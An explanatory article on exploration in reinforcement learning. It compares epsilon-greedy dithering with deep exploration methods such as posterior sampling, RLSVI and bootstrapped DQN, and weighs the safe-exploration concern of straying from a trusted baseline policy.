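# Random action noise versus deep exploration in reinforcement learning, and how far each strays from a safe baseline policy

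## Exploration, baseline policies and a warning from 2016

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment such as a video game or a factory floor, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Nobody shows it the right answers, so it sometimes has to try actions that do not look best on present information to find out how much reward they bring. Researchers call this exploration, and they call acting on what the agent has already learned exploitation.

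An agent can explore by usually taking the action it rates best and occasionally taking a random one. It can also adopt one guess about how the world works and act on that guess for many steps in a row. Sticking to a guess can make learning exponentially faster, but it can also take the agent far from any behaviour that people have checked. The risk is small in a video game but considerable when flying a helicopter. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give that risk, and about whether random actions are really the milder choice.

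### The basic terms, on seven squares

In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) use a toy world of seven squares in a row. The agent starts on the middle square, can step left or right, and returns to the start after three steps. It knows that the left end gives a small reward, but it doesn't know what the right end gives. Suppose the left end gives a reward of 0.1 and each step to the right subtracts 0.01. Suppose also that the right end gives either a reward of 1 or a penalty of 1, which the agent considers equally likely.

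The square on which the agent stands is the *state*, stepping left or right are the *actions*, and the payments and costs are the *rewards*. One run of three steps is an *episode*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. "Always go left" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin on every square". The *value function* of a policy π gives the total reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π to the end of the episode, at step H:

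$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s\right]$$

From the middle square, "always go left" has a value of 0.1. If the right end holds the prize, "always go right" has a value of 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, and no policy does better. Many learning agents use a related function, Q(s, a), which is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The agent can choose its next action by comparing Q across the actions.

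*Regret* is the reward that an agent loses, while it learns, by not following the best policy from the outset. Over L episodes, with V* for the value of the best policy and π_ℓ for the policy in episode ℓ, it comes to

$$\text{Regret}(L)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(V^{*}(s_0)-V^{\pi_\ell}(s_0)\right)$$

An agent that goes left when the prize is at the right end loses 0.87 in every episode, or 87 after a hundred episodes. Regret measures only lost reward, so breaking a robot counts only to the extent that the designer included it in the reward.

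An agent that never explores guesses that the right end is worth zero on average, because the possible prize and the possible penalty cancel. Getting there subtracts 0.03 from its reward, while the left end gives a certain reward of 0.1, so the agent goes left in every episode. The estimate is reasonable, but going left produces no data about the right end, so nothing corrects it, and regret grows for as long as the agent runs. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) explain more generally that a purely exploiting agent avoids any poorly understood action with an unattractive estimate, even though trying it once might lead to more reward on every later visit.

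### Noise on single actions

The simplest cure is *epsilon-greedy* exploration. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action it rates best, and with probability ε it draws an action at random from the set A of all available actions:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon+\dfrac{\varepsilon}{|A|} & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest } Q(s,a)\\[2ex]\dfrac{\varepsilon}{|A|} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

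The upper line includes an extra ε/|A| because the random draw can also pick the best action. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the action with the higher estimated value 95% of the time.

*Boltzmann* exploration, also known as softmax, makes the size of the gap count:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(Q(s,a')/\tau\right)}$$

The number τ is the temperature. Near zero it gives almost pure exploitation, and as it rises the choice approaches a fair draw among all actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets the two rules side by side for ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. Some of the rows:

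| Estimate for action 1 | Estimate for action 2 | Chance of action 1, epsilon-greedy | Chance of action 1, Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 4.90 | 5.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 5.05 | 4.95 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 8.00 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

An epsilon-greedy agent tries an action that looks terrible exactly as often as one that looks slightly worse than the best, whereas a Boltzmann agent rarely tries the terrible-looking one. This sometimes makes Boltzmann exploration safer, but the protection depends on how accurate the agent's value estimates are, and an agent explores precisely when those estimates are poor.

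Both rules are forms of *dithering*, in which the agent draws its random changes afresh at every step. This is slow on the seven squares because the agent rates left as the better action everywhere on the way to the right end, so an epsilon-greedy agent gets there only if it draws three unlikely steps in a row. With ε = 0.1 the chance is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about once in 8,000 episodes, and each further square would make the wait twenty times longer. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) write in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that independent changes at each step can turn into an inefficient random walk, whereas following one altered policy consistently could reach a greater variety of states.

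Even so, dithering was the most widely used kind of exploration when Osband and colleagues wrote in 2017. They thought this was mainly because no better method was computationally practical on large problems. Designers often start with a lot of noise and reduce it as the agent learns. For instance, in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) started one of their agents at ε = 1, where every action is random, and in most of their test environments lowered ε to 0.01 over 900,000 steps.

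### What makes exploration deep

*Deep exploration* is exploration directed over many steps. The agent accepts early losses, or steps that yield no information, to reach a place where it can learn something later. On the seven squares, the first two steps to the right yield neither reward nor information, so they make sense only as part of a plan that includes the third.

*Posterior sampling* is one way to get such a plan. Before each episode, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world, with a probability that matches the evidence so far, and acts for the whole episode as if it were true. Here the draw is a coin toss between prize and penalty. When it comes up "prize", the agent walks right three times. On average, the agent needs two episodes to do this instead of 8,000. By contrast, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, let an agent repeat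 a random action for a random number of steps. This carries the agent further than ordinary dithering, but gives it no hypothesis to test.

If the penalty had been at the right end, the posterior-sampling agent would have reached it just as quickly. The epsilon-greedy agent would have taken about 8,000 episodes to reach it by chance for the first time.

### Where a baseline policy comes from

A penalty of 1 in a toy problem does no harm, but exploration in real systems can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a drone, which cannot crash thousands of times to learn to fly, and a medical system, which cannot try dangerous treatments at random. Such systems usually already have a *baseline policy*, a way of behaving that people trust even if it is slow or wasteful. On the seven squares, it would be "always go left".

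An agent can learn a baseline policy by imitating human demonstrations before it explores. The baseline can also be an older controller, such as the autopilot that a learning system is meant to replace. For a language model, it is usually the model before reinforcement learning, called the reference policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways to get a baseline. Engineers with a simulator can set a bound on how far it may differ from reality and train a policy that stays safe in every environment within that bound. Engineers with existing data can train a policy on a model of the data and penalise it for entering situations the data don't cover. Both methods produce cautious policies that earn less reward than they could, which is the reason to explore beyond them.

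Doing nothing is often a bad baseline policy, even though it looks like the obvious one. For example, it is not safe for a robot to suddenly stop moving while it carries a heavy box. Leike and colleagues raise the related problem that measuring an agent against inaction rewards the wrong things when the situation would turn out badly if left alone.

"Safe" also needs a definition. Wendl and colleagues track costs separately from rewards and require that, with high probability, the expected total cost stays within a fixed budget in every episode of learning. They tolerate poor performance during learning as long as this requirement is met. Other researchers start with safe places rather than safe behaviour. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a rover on Mars that starts within a patch of ground known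 to be safe and gradually enlarges it. Knowing that a place is safe isn't enough for the rover to act safely, because it still has to get there and back, so their method checks for that too.

How far an agent strays from its baseline depends on the measure. If the baseline is "always go left", which the agent on the seven squares also rates best, an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 follows it throughout about 86% of episodes and nearly always strays by only a single step in the rest. Before it has seen the right end, the posterior-sampling agent follows the baseline throughout half its episodes and goes right at every step in the other half. It therefore strays ten times as often per action, and the gap is far wider when measured by where the agents end up.

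### The 2016 warning

The best-known statement of the worry is in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists safe exploration among five research problems concerning accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Its running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The paper points out that a bad exploratory move in an Atari game loses some points, whereas one in the real world may destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave.

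"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" criticizes two simple exploration methods, epsilon-greedy and R-max, for making no attempt to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy picks actions at random, and R-max, an older algorithm, treats whatever the agent has not tried as if it were excellent. The paper warns that more sophisticated strategies, which follow one coherent policy over a long stretch, could have even greater potential for harm, because "a coherently chosen bad policy may be more insidious than mere random actions". It cites a paper by Osband and colleagues from earlier in 2016. Their method, bootstrapped DQN, trains several value estimates side by side and follows one of them for a whole episode.

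Amodei and colleagues offer no experiment or proof for this. They make the claim in one sentence, hedged with a "could" and a "may", and do not explain how a coherent policy would do more damage, how much more, or in what kind of environment. The idea is plausible because, on the seven squares, noise pushes the agent one step off course and its ordinary policy brings it back, while an agent following a plan keeps going. They also saw a possible safety benefit in bootstrapped DQN. A page later, they cite the same work as a source of uncertainty estimates that could help make agents more cautious.

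The paper's suggested remedies are more specific than its warning. One is to train on a small set of demonstrations and use the result as a baseline policy, so that exploration away from it "can be limited in magnitude". The paper does not specify whether magnitude means the share of unusual actions or the distance the agent ends up from familiar ground, and the seven squares example shows that the two can differ. Another remedy is to let the agent explore freely wherever it could recover from even the worst action, as with a quadcopter high above the ground. A third is to use a trusted policy to judge what is recoverable, so the aircraft may dive as long as that policy could still pull it out in time.

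They also called for a suite of toy environments with hazards for agents that explore carelessly, and Leike and colleagues built something similar a year later. In one of their environments, a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island to a goal, and it receives a reading of its distance from the water at every step. Two standard agents that explored through random actions learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times. Neither had any means of acting on the reading. Random action noise can therefore cause harm, but the experiment did not include a coherent explorer, so it does not show whether one would have entered the water more or less often.

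Researchers who follow Osband and colleagues argue that agents should learn fast through deep exploration, because dithering can need exponentially more experience, which real systems cannot supply. A second view, which derives from Amodei and colleagues, is that coherent exploration is more dangerous, because an agent that commits to a bad plan can do harm that scattered random actions would not. Wendl and colleagues hold a third view, that an agent can explore deeply as long as it has a trusted baseline policy and falls back on it before the danger grows too large.

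## The case for deep exploration

The argument for deep exploration starts from the scarcity of data. In 2017 Osband and colleagues pointed out that the famous successes of reinforcement learning in backgammon, Atari games and Go all relied on crude exploration, which was workable because the programs learned in simulation. One Go program trained on hundreds of billions to trillions of simulated games. Real systems yield far less data, so Osband and colleagues judge an exploration method by how many episodes it needs.

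### A chest at the bottom of the sea

The main example is a diver on a grid with N rows and N columns. She starts in the top left square. At every step she sinks one row and moves one column left or right (at the left edge, "left" takes her straight down), so an episode lasts N steps. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, and she considers the two equally likely. Each step to the right along the diagonal has a reward of −0.01/N, which adds up to −0.01 over the whole trip. Steps to the left have a reward of 0. The best policy is to go right at every step if the chest holds treasure, for a total of 0.99, and left at every step if it holds the bomb, for a total of 0.

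The diver has two buttons, and the one that moves her right varies from square to square. She can only find out which it is by pressing one, but a single press is enough for each square.

She moves at most one column per row, so a single step to the left puts the chest out of reach for the rest of the episode. Of the 2^N possible sequences of left and right, only one opens the chest. A diver who picks a button at random on every square therefore gets there with probability

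$$\underbrace{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times\cdots\times\tfrac12}_{N\text{ steps}}=\left(\tfrac12\right)^{N}$$

An agent that succeeds with probability 2^-N in each independent episode needs 2^N episodes on average to succeed once. That is 1,024 episodes for N = 10 and about a million for N = 20. For N = 50, the grid has only 2,500 squares, but the agent would need about 1.1 quadrillion episodes, which would take about 36 years at a million episodes per second.

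Epsilon-greedy exploration is even slower than flipping a fair coin. Once the diver knows the buttons, she rates left as the better action all along the diagonal, just as the agent on the seven squares did. With ε = 0.1, she therefore goes right 5% of the time instead of 50%. Boltzmann exploration is no faster than a fair coin either, and no form of dithering can do better than 2^N here.

A diver who only exploits learns what the buttons on the first square do and then always goes left. A *myopic* explorer also values information, but only what the next step will reveal. Once she knows what the buttons on the first square do, stepping right costs money and teaches her nothing right away, so she goes left too. A deep explorer also values what the step would let her learn later.

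One way to do so is through optimism. The optimistic diver assumes that the chest holds treasure until she has seen otherwise. She goes right wherever she knows which button does that, and guesses on the first square where she doesn't. If she guesses wrong, she falls off the diagonal, but she now knows the correct button for that square. She learns the button for at least one more square in every failed episode, and the diagonal has only N squares, so she needs about N episodes at worst and about half that on average.

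The randomised diver uses posterior sampling, as in the example with seven squares. She behaves like the optimist when she draws "treasure" but keeps left when she draws "bomb", so she needs about twice as many episodes as the optimist.

| Method | Expected episodes to learn the best policy | For N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest possible | proportional to N | about 25 |
| Pure exploitation | infinite | infinite |
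| Myopic exploration | infinite | infinite |
| Dithering | proportional to 2^N | at least 1.1 quadrillion |
| Optimism | proportional to N | about 25 |
| Randomised, one draw per episode | proportional to N | about 50 |

Osband and colleagues designed this problem to show the difference as starkly as possible, and they call it a sanity check. It proves that the gap between dithering and deep exploration can be exponential, but it doesn't show how often real tasks resemble the diver's.

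### Posterior sampling

Optimism does slightly better than randomising on the grid, but the random draw can be preferable in larger problems because it takes less computation. An optimistic agent has to search through all the worlds consistent with the data to find the most favourable one, while an agent that draws one of those worlds at random only has to solve that one.

The idea goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, and Malcolm Strens brought it to reinforcement learning in 2000. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, gave the method its present name, PSRL, and proved the first bound on its regret. PSRL works with Markov decision processes, which are complete descriptions of a possible world that list the probability of every next state and reward for each action in each state.

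1. The designer supplies a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible world.
2. Before episode k, the agent draws one world, M_k, from its current probabilities.
3. It computes the best policy for M_k.
4. It follows that policy to the end of the episode, whatever happens on the way.
5. It updates its probabilities with what it saw, and returns to step 2.

The agent is as likely to pick a policy as that policy is to be the best, given the evidence so far. As evidence builds up, the draws become more alike and the agent explores less, so nobody has to decide in advance how fast to reduce ε.

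The proof rests on a simple observation. Given the data so far, the agent's uncertainty about the true world M* is exactly the distribution from which it drew M_k. On average, then, the best achievable reward in M_k equals the best achievable reward in M*, and one can replace the other in the formula for regret. With π_k for the policy in episode k:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}_{M^*}-V^{\pi_k}_{M^*}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi_k}_{M_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{M^*}\right]$$

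The left side is the regret, which depends on the unknown best policy. The right side is the reward the agent's policy would be expected to earn in the imagined world minus the reward the same policy would be expected to earn in the real one. So on average, the agent's regret is only as large as its overestimate of the reward. When it overestimates, it collects data where the imagined world was wrong, so it can't repeat the same mistake for long. A diver who expects treasure and finds the bomb loses 1.01 once. That is a small regret, though the harm from a real bomb could be much greater.

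Osband and colleagues showed that regret grows no faster than τS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, where τ is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. The result holds for any prior, as long as the true environment is drawn from that prior.

Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, compared PSRL with UCRL2, the standard optimistic algorithm, and found that PSRL did much better in simulation. To keep the computation manageable, UCRL2 puts a separate margin of error around each state and action and assumes the best about all of them at once. This is a bit like planning a drive on the assumption that every traffic light will be green. Any one light might be green, but all of them are so unlikely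 to be green that the plan is a poor guide to what is worth trying.

### Why the agent has to hold its draw

Suppose the randomised diver makes a new draw at every step instead of once per dive. On each square of the diagonal, the draw comes up "bomb" half the time and she goes left. Her chance of reaching the chest is (1/2)^N, the same as for the diver who presses buttons at random. Each of her actions follows from a sensible hypothesis, but she rarely keeps the same hypothesis long enough to reach the chest.

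*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) makes the same argument with a chain of states in which the agent learns something only if it takes N steps in one direction. If the agent draws a new sample from its posterior at every step, its chance of reaching either end in time is exponentially small, but if it keeps one sample for the whole episode, it can learn the best policy in a single episode.

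When a task has no episodes, the designer has to choose how long the agent should keep each draw. Strens suggested roughly the number of steps the agent needs to plan ahead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adopts this suggestion, and its agent draws again once the remaining rewards are too distant to matter much. The choice also determines how long the agent acts on a hypothesis that may be false.

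### Noise in the data instead of the actions

PSRL maintains a probability distribution over possible worlds and has to solve one of them before every episode, which is feasible for a few hundred states but not for a video game. Practical systems usually skip the model of the world and estimate the value function Q directly. *Randomised least-squares value iteration* (RLSVI) was designed for such systems. It generates a random, plausible Q by adding noise to the agent's records, without tracking a distribution.

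Before each episode, the agent goes through its stored steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. To each reward it adds a random number z from a bell curve with variance v. It also draws random parameters θᵖ from a prior with variance λ. Then it fits a value function to these altered records by least squares, first for one step ahead, then for two, and so on up to the horizon H:

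$$\theta_{h+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\Big(r+z+\max_{a'}Q_{\theta_h}(s',a')-Q_{\theta}(s,a)\Big)^2+\frac{v}{\lambda}\,\lVert\theta^{p}-\theta\rVert^2$$

The sum pulls Q towards the altered rewards plus the value of the best next action. The last term pulls it towards the random parameters and matters only where data are scarce. The agent then takes the highest-valued action at every step until the episode ends. This procedure samples exactly from the posterior distribution in ordinary linear regression, but only approximately when values span many steps.

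Noise added to the data, unlike noise added to actions, has less effect as the agent gains experience. If an agent has tried an action a thousand times, the thousand random numbers nearly cancel and barely move its estimate of the action's value, while the estimate for an action tried once stays noisy. An RLSVI agent therefore stops trying an action once it has enough data to identify the action as bad, which an epsilon-greedy agent never does.

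Osband and colleagues explain how deep exploration arises with an example of four states. The agent has tried the action "down" in state 4 only once and everything else many times, so its estimate for that action is noisy. Because the fit works backwards from the end, states from which the agent can reach state 4 inherit part of the noise. In an episode where the noise is favourable, state 4 looks attractive from several steps away and the agent heads for it. This requires using the same random numbers in all H rounds of the fit. With new ones in each round, state 4 would look good in some rounds and bad in others, and the differences would average out.

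They also proved a bound for RLSVI with a separate table entry for each state and action. Here |X| is the number of states possible at each time step, |A| the number of actions, L the number of episodes, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors:

$$\text{BayesRegret}(L)\;\le\;\tilde{O}\left(H^{2}\sqrt{|X|\,|A|\,L}\right)$$

Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore halves the average regret per episode. For comparison, *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) gives an example in which the regret of the same least-squares method with epsilon-greedy or Boltzmann exploration grows exponentially with the number of states, whatever features the designer chooses.

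The bound rests on strong assumptions. Rewards are either 0 or 1. The transition probabilities for each action in each state come from independent Dirichlet distributions, so learning about one action gives the agent no information about any other. The designer starts every estimate at H, the highest possible total reward, and sets the variance of the noise to 3H². The bound also applies to *Bayesian* regret, an average over all the worlds the prior allows, so regret in some of them may be much larger. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Russo, 2019) proves a looser bound that holds in every world.

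In experiments on the diver's grid with N = 10, RLSVI learned faster than UCRL2 and slightly slower than PSRL. At N = 50, with simple linear features in place of a table, its regret per episode vanished long before a dithering agent would be expected to reach the chest. Over a range of grid sizes, its learning time grew roughly with the square of N. Osband and colleagues had chosen features that could represent the true values exactly, which real designers can't do. When they corrupted the features, RLSVI still worked up to a point, and it worked better with more features.

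### Bootstrapped DQN

In 2016 Osband and colleagues brought posterior-style exploration to video games with Bootstrapped DQN. It builds on DQN, or deep Q-network, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. DQN estimates Q with one neural network and explores by epsilon-greedy. Bootstrapped DQN splits the last layers of this network into K "heads", each with its own estimate of Q, which stand in for K draws from a posterior. It picks one head at random for each episode and follows it to the end. All heads can learn from the resulting data, and random marks decide which head trains on which part.

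The heads start with different random weights, so they disagree about situations that the agent hasn't seen. This lets the agent explore a long chain of states without a head that starts with the right plan for all of it, which would be very unlikely. Suppose the agent has never gone past the halfway point of the chain. If one head happens to overrate the next step, its own training gradually passes the high estimate back to the start, because each state's value depends on that of the next. When that head is chosen to control the agent, the agent walks to the halfway point and one step beyond.

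Osband and colleagues tested this on chains of varying length, with a modest reward near the start and a large one at the far end. Each agent had 2,000 episodes, and every test used three random seeds. They estimated that any shallow method would need at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes in expectation to learn a chain of length N, which exceeds the budget from N = 22 onwards. Only bootstrapped DQN scaled well to long chains. A version that drew a new head at every step failed, as the argument about holding a draw predicts. A version that let the heads vote on each action also failed, despite having the same network and training. Evidently, keeping several value estimates is not enough unless the agent, for a while, acts on just one of them. Three seeds is a small sample, and with a different encoding of the states, two of ten runs didn't learn the best policy within 2,000 episodes.

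The results were more modest on 49 Atari games. A version with ten heads reached human-level scores on average 30% faster than DQN, but its peak scores were roughly the same and it took less than 20% more computing time. Osband and colleagues dropped the random marks for these games because the marks made little difference. Every head therefore saw all the data, and the heads differed only because they had different starting weights and were trained separately.

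A 30% gain is useful but far from exponential. "Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" attributes this to the small rewards that mark the way to a high score in many Atari games, which let an agent start learning with noise alone. Bootstrapped DQN stood out more in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. It found the first key after 20 million frames, whereas DQN had seen no reward after 200 million. However, Bootstrapped DQN failed to learn from the discovery. In Frostbite it reached the second level much sooner than DQN, but its performance then collapsed because training became unstable.

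### What randomised priors add

Bootstrapped DQN has a weakness in tasks that call for deep exploration. If an agent has never received a reward, every reward in its data is zero. Every head can fit this data by predicting zero everywhere, even in states the agent has never visited. When the heads all agree in this way, exploration stops.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a small change. Each member k of the ensemble becomes the sum of two networks:

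$$Q_k(s,a)=f_{\theta_k}(s,a)+p_k(s,a)$$

Each ensemble member adds the outputs of two networks. One has random weights that never change, and training adjusts the other so that the sum matches the data. Where there are plenty of data, the trained network learns to cancel out the fixed one, and the members make similar predictions. Elsewhere it hasn't learned to do this, so the fixed networks keep the members' predictions different. Some members will overestimate the value of an unvisited state and lead the agent there, even if the agent has never seen a reward.

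The paper tests the idea on a version of the diver's grid that always holds treasure. With 20 members, five seeds and up to 500,000 episodes, the ensemble with random priors solved grids up to N = 60, and its learning time grew roughly with the cube of N. At N = 60, dithering would need about a billion billion episodes. Ensembles without the priors beat epsilon-greedy but failed on larger grids. The paper compares finding the one rewarding route to looking for "a piece of hay in a needle-stack", because almost every other policy that explores lowers the agent's reward.

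A task from robotics gave the same result. A pole hangs from a cart, and the agent has to swing it up and balance it by pushing the cart. Each push carries a small penalty, and the agent earns reward only when the pole stands upright near the middle of the track. Osband and colleagues found that DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration learned to keep the cart still, however gradually they reduced the noise. An ensemble of 20 networks with random priors learned to swing the pole up and balance it. In their 2018 version of the task, an ensemble without priors never earned positive reward either. Priors also improved results in Montezuma's Revenge, though the evidence comes from only three runs.

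The random network contains no knowledge about the task. It makes unvisited states look promising to some ensemble members regardless of what is there. A designer could build real knowledge into the fixed part, but this was left for later work.

### New results in 2025 and 2026

For a long time, nobody knew whether PSRL in its original form was as good as theory allows. The 2013 bound was larger than the best possible one by a factor of √(SH), which is 50 for a problem with 100 states and 25 steps. Osband and Van Roy reduced this factor to √H, or 5 here, but only for priors in which every state and action is independent of the others. They conjectured that the remaining factor could also be removed.

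Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved in September 2026 that it does. With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, the leading term of PSRL's Bayesian regret is

$$\tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{SAH^{3}K}\right)$$

Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better against the hardest prior. The result holds for every prior, including those in which parts of the world are related. This matters in practice because most real knowledge involves such relationships. For example, a driver who finds one bridge icy expects the next one to be icy too.

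The analysis was difficult because the agent computes its expected values from its sampled model of the world, so errors in the values are correlated with errors in the model. Goo and Hong compare both the sampled world and the true one with the transition frequencies the agent has observed, which splits the error into three parts. Two parts compare each world's transitions with the observed frequencies, using that world's own values, and standard tools can handle these. The third depends on how far the two worlds' values differ, and they prove that this difference is too small to affect the leading term.

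The theorem assumes that the agent can draw exactly from its posterior and solve the drawn world exactly. Its bound also has a second term, S²AH² up to logarithmic factors, which barely grows with the number of episodes but dominates at the beginning, so the theorem gives little assurance about the first episodes, when the agent knows least. The guarantee is also still an average over the prior. The textbook *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the algorithm can therefore still learn badly in particular worlds, and that several later methods add optimism to deal with them.

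*Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) proves a regret bound that holds in every world with high probability. Its algorithm, PSQL, is also much simpler than PSRL. PSQL needs no model of the world, and for each Q-value it keeps a bell curve that narrows as the agent gains experience. Its regret over T total steps is at most H²√(SAT), up to logarithmic factors, which is a factor of H above the best possible, H√(SAT).

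PSQL can explore deeply even though it draws new values at every step, because its stored values remain optimistic. All estimates start at the highest possible value, and when the algorithm updates an estimate, it credits the next state with the highest of several draws. This carries the optimism back step by step to the start of the episode. According to the PSQL paper, with only a single draw, each stage would be optimistic with some probability p, and all H stages together with probability p^H. For p = 0.16, close to the figure in the paper's proof, the probability for ten stages would be about one in a hundred million. Yet the single-draw version did better in the paper's experiments, and the proof of a bound for it is left to future work. Redrawing at every step therefore prevents deep exploration when the draw alone points the agent towards a distant goal, as it does for the diver,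 but an agent can still explore deeply if its stored values already point that way.

*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses posterior sampling for a different aim, which is to find the best policy with as little data as possible, without counting the reward lost during learning. This suits a training phase in which mistakes do no harm, but is a poor fit for a system already in use.

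Exact sampling from a posterior is still infeasible on large problems, so researchers use substitutes. *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) approximates PSRL with a learned neural model of the world. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), the "posterior" is a summary, written by a language model, of what is known and still uncertain about its surroundings. The paper reports that the agent explores hard problems as efficiently as the original algorithm. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies the principle to robots that follow written instructions. It draws one wording of the instruction for each attempt, and a second model revises the choice of wordings based on how the attempts went. The regret bound for PSRL does not carry over to any of these substitutes, because its proof requires the imagined world and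 the true one to have exactly the same distribution.

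## The case that coherent exploration is more dangerous

The 2016 warning about coherent exploration came without an argument, but one can be made. Some accidents happen only after many wrong steps in a row. Random noise almost never produces such a sequence, but an agent that commits to a false hypothesis can produce one in its first episode. Posterior sampling also picks its hypothesis without regard to how much harm a mistake would do, and the agent often reaches states the baseline policy has never visited. Most of these claims can be checked with simple arithmetic.

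*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) similarly objects that deep exploration, as Osband and colleagues proposed it in 2016, tries a varied set of policies but "does not address the safety issue". The paper requires a safe policy to perform at least as well as the baseline. Because this requirement concerns overall performance, a policy could meet it and still occasionally wreck the machine, provided it earned enough reward the rest of the time. Judging the 2016 warning requires measures that show which kinds of departure from the baseline lead to which kinds of harm.

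### Four measures of distance from a baseline

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, A and B, in episodes of 50 steps. The baseline policy always takes A. A *noisy* policy adds epsilon-greedy exploration to the baseline with ε = 0.1, so it takes B with probability 0.05 at each step. A *committed* policy takes B at every step.

*Total variation* compares the probabilities of whole trajectories, where a trajectory τ is everything that happens in one episode. With π for the exploring policy and β for the baseline, it is

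$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\beta)=\frac12\sum_{\tau}\left|P_{\pi}(\tau)-P_{\beta}(\tau)\right|$$

Because the baseline here always does the same thing, this is the chance that an episode departs from the baseline at least once. That chance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, for the noisy policy and 100% for the committed policy.

Total variation limits how much exploration can raise the probability of any kind of accident. If the baseline has an accident in 1% of episodes and the total variation is 0.05, the exploring policy has one in at most 6%. With a total variation of 0.92, the limit is 93%, which guarantees almost nothing. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows for language models that small differences at each step add up quickly. If two policies differ by at most d at every step, the distributions of situations they face at step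 t can differ by up to (t − 1)d. With d = 0.05, this limit reaches 1 at step 21 and rules nothing out from then on.

*KL divergence* measures how much likelier the exploring policy makes the things it does, on a logarithmic scale and on average:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_{\tau}P_{\pi}(\tau)\,\ln\frac{P_{\pi}(\tau)}{P_{\beta}(\tau)}$$

The natural logarithm gives the divergence in nats. The divergence over an episode is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the situations that the first policy reaches. The order of the two policies matters. With the exploring policy first, the divergence is infinite if that policy ever does something that the baseline never does, so the noisy and committed policies both have infinite divergence from "always A".

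We can get a finite number by using the noisy policy itself as the baseline, since many real baselines are somewhat random. At each step, the committed policy takes an action that this baseline takes with probability 0.05, which contributes ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3 nats. Over 50 steps the total is 50 ln 20, or about 150 nats, which means the noisy baseline would take B at all 50 steps about once in 10⁶⁵ episodes.

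A small KL divergence also keeps total variation small. Pinsker's inequality states that

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$$

so 0.02 nats over an episode means that accidents become at most 10 percentage points more common. The protection is much weaker for rare disasters. If the baseline has one chance in a million of a particular disaster, a policy only one nat away can have a chance of nearly one in ten. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives the general form. For an outcome with baseline probability p, a limit of δ nats lets its probability grow by a factor of up to 1 + √(δ/2)/p, and this factor has no ceiling as p shrinks.

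Because KL divergence is an average, it can also be small when the policies differ greatly in a rare situation. Suppose a robot comes to an open stairwell in one episode out of 10,000, and the exploring policy differs from the baseline by one nat there and not at all elsewhere. The divergence over the episode is then 0.0001 nats. Li and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that no limit on the total divergence over an episode bounds the divergence at the worst single step.

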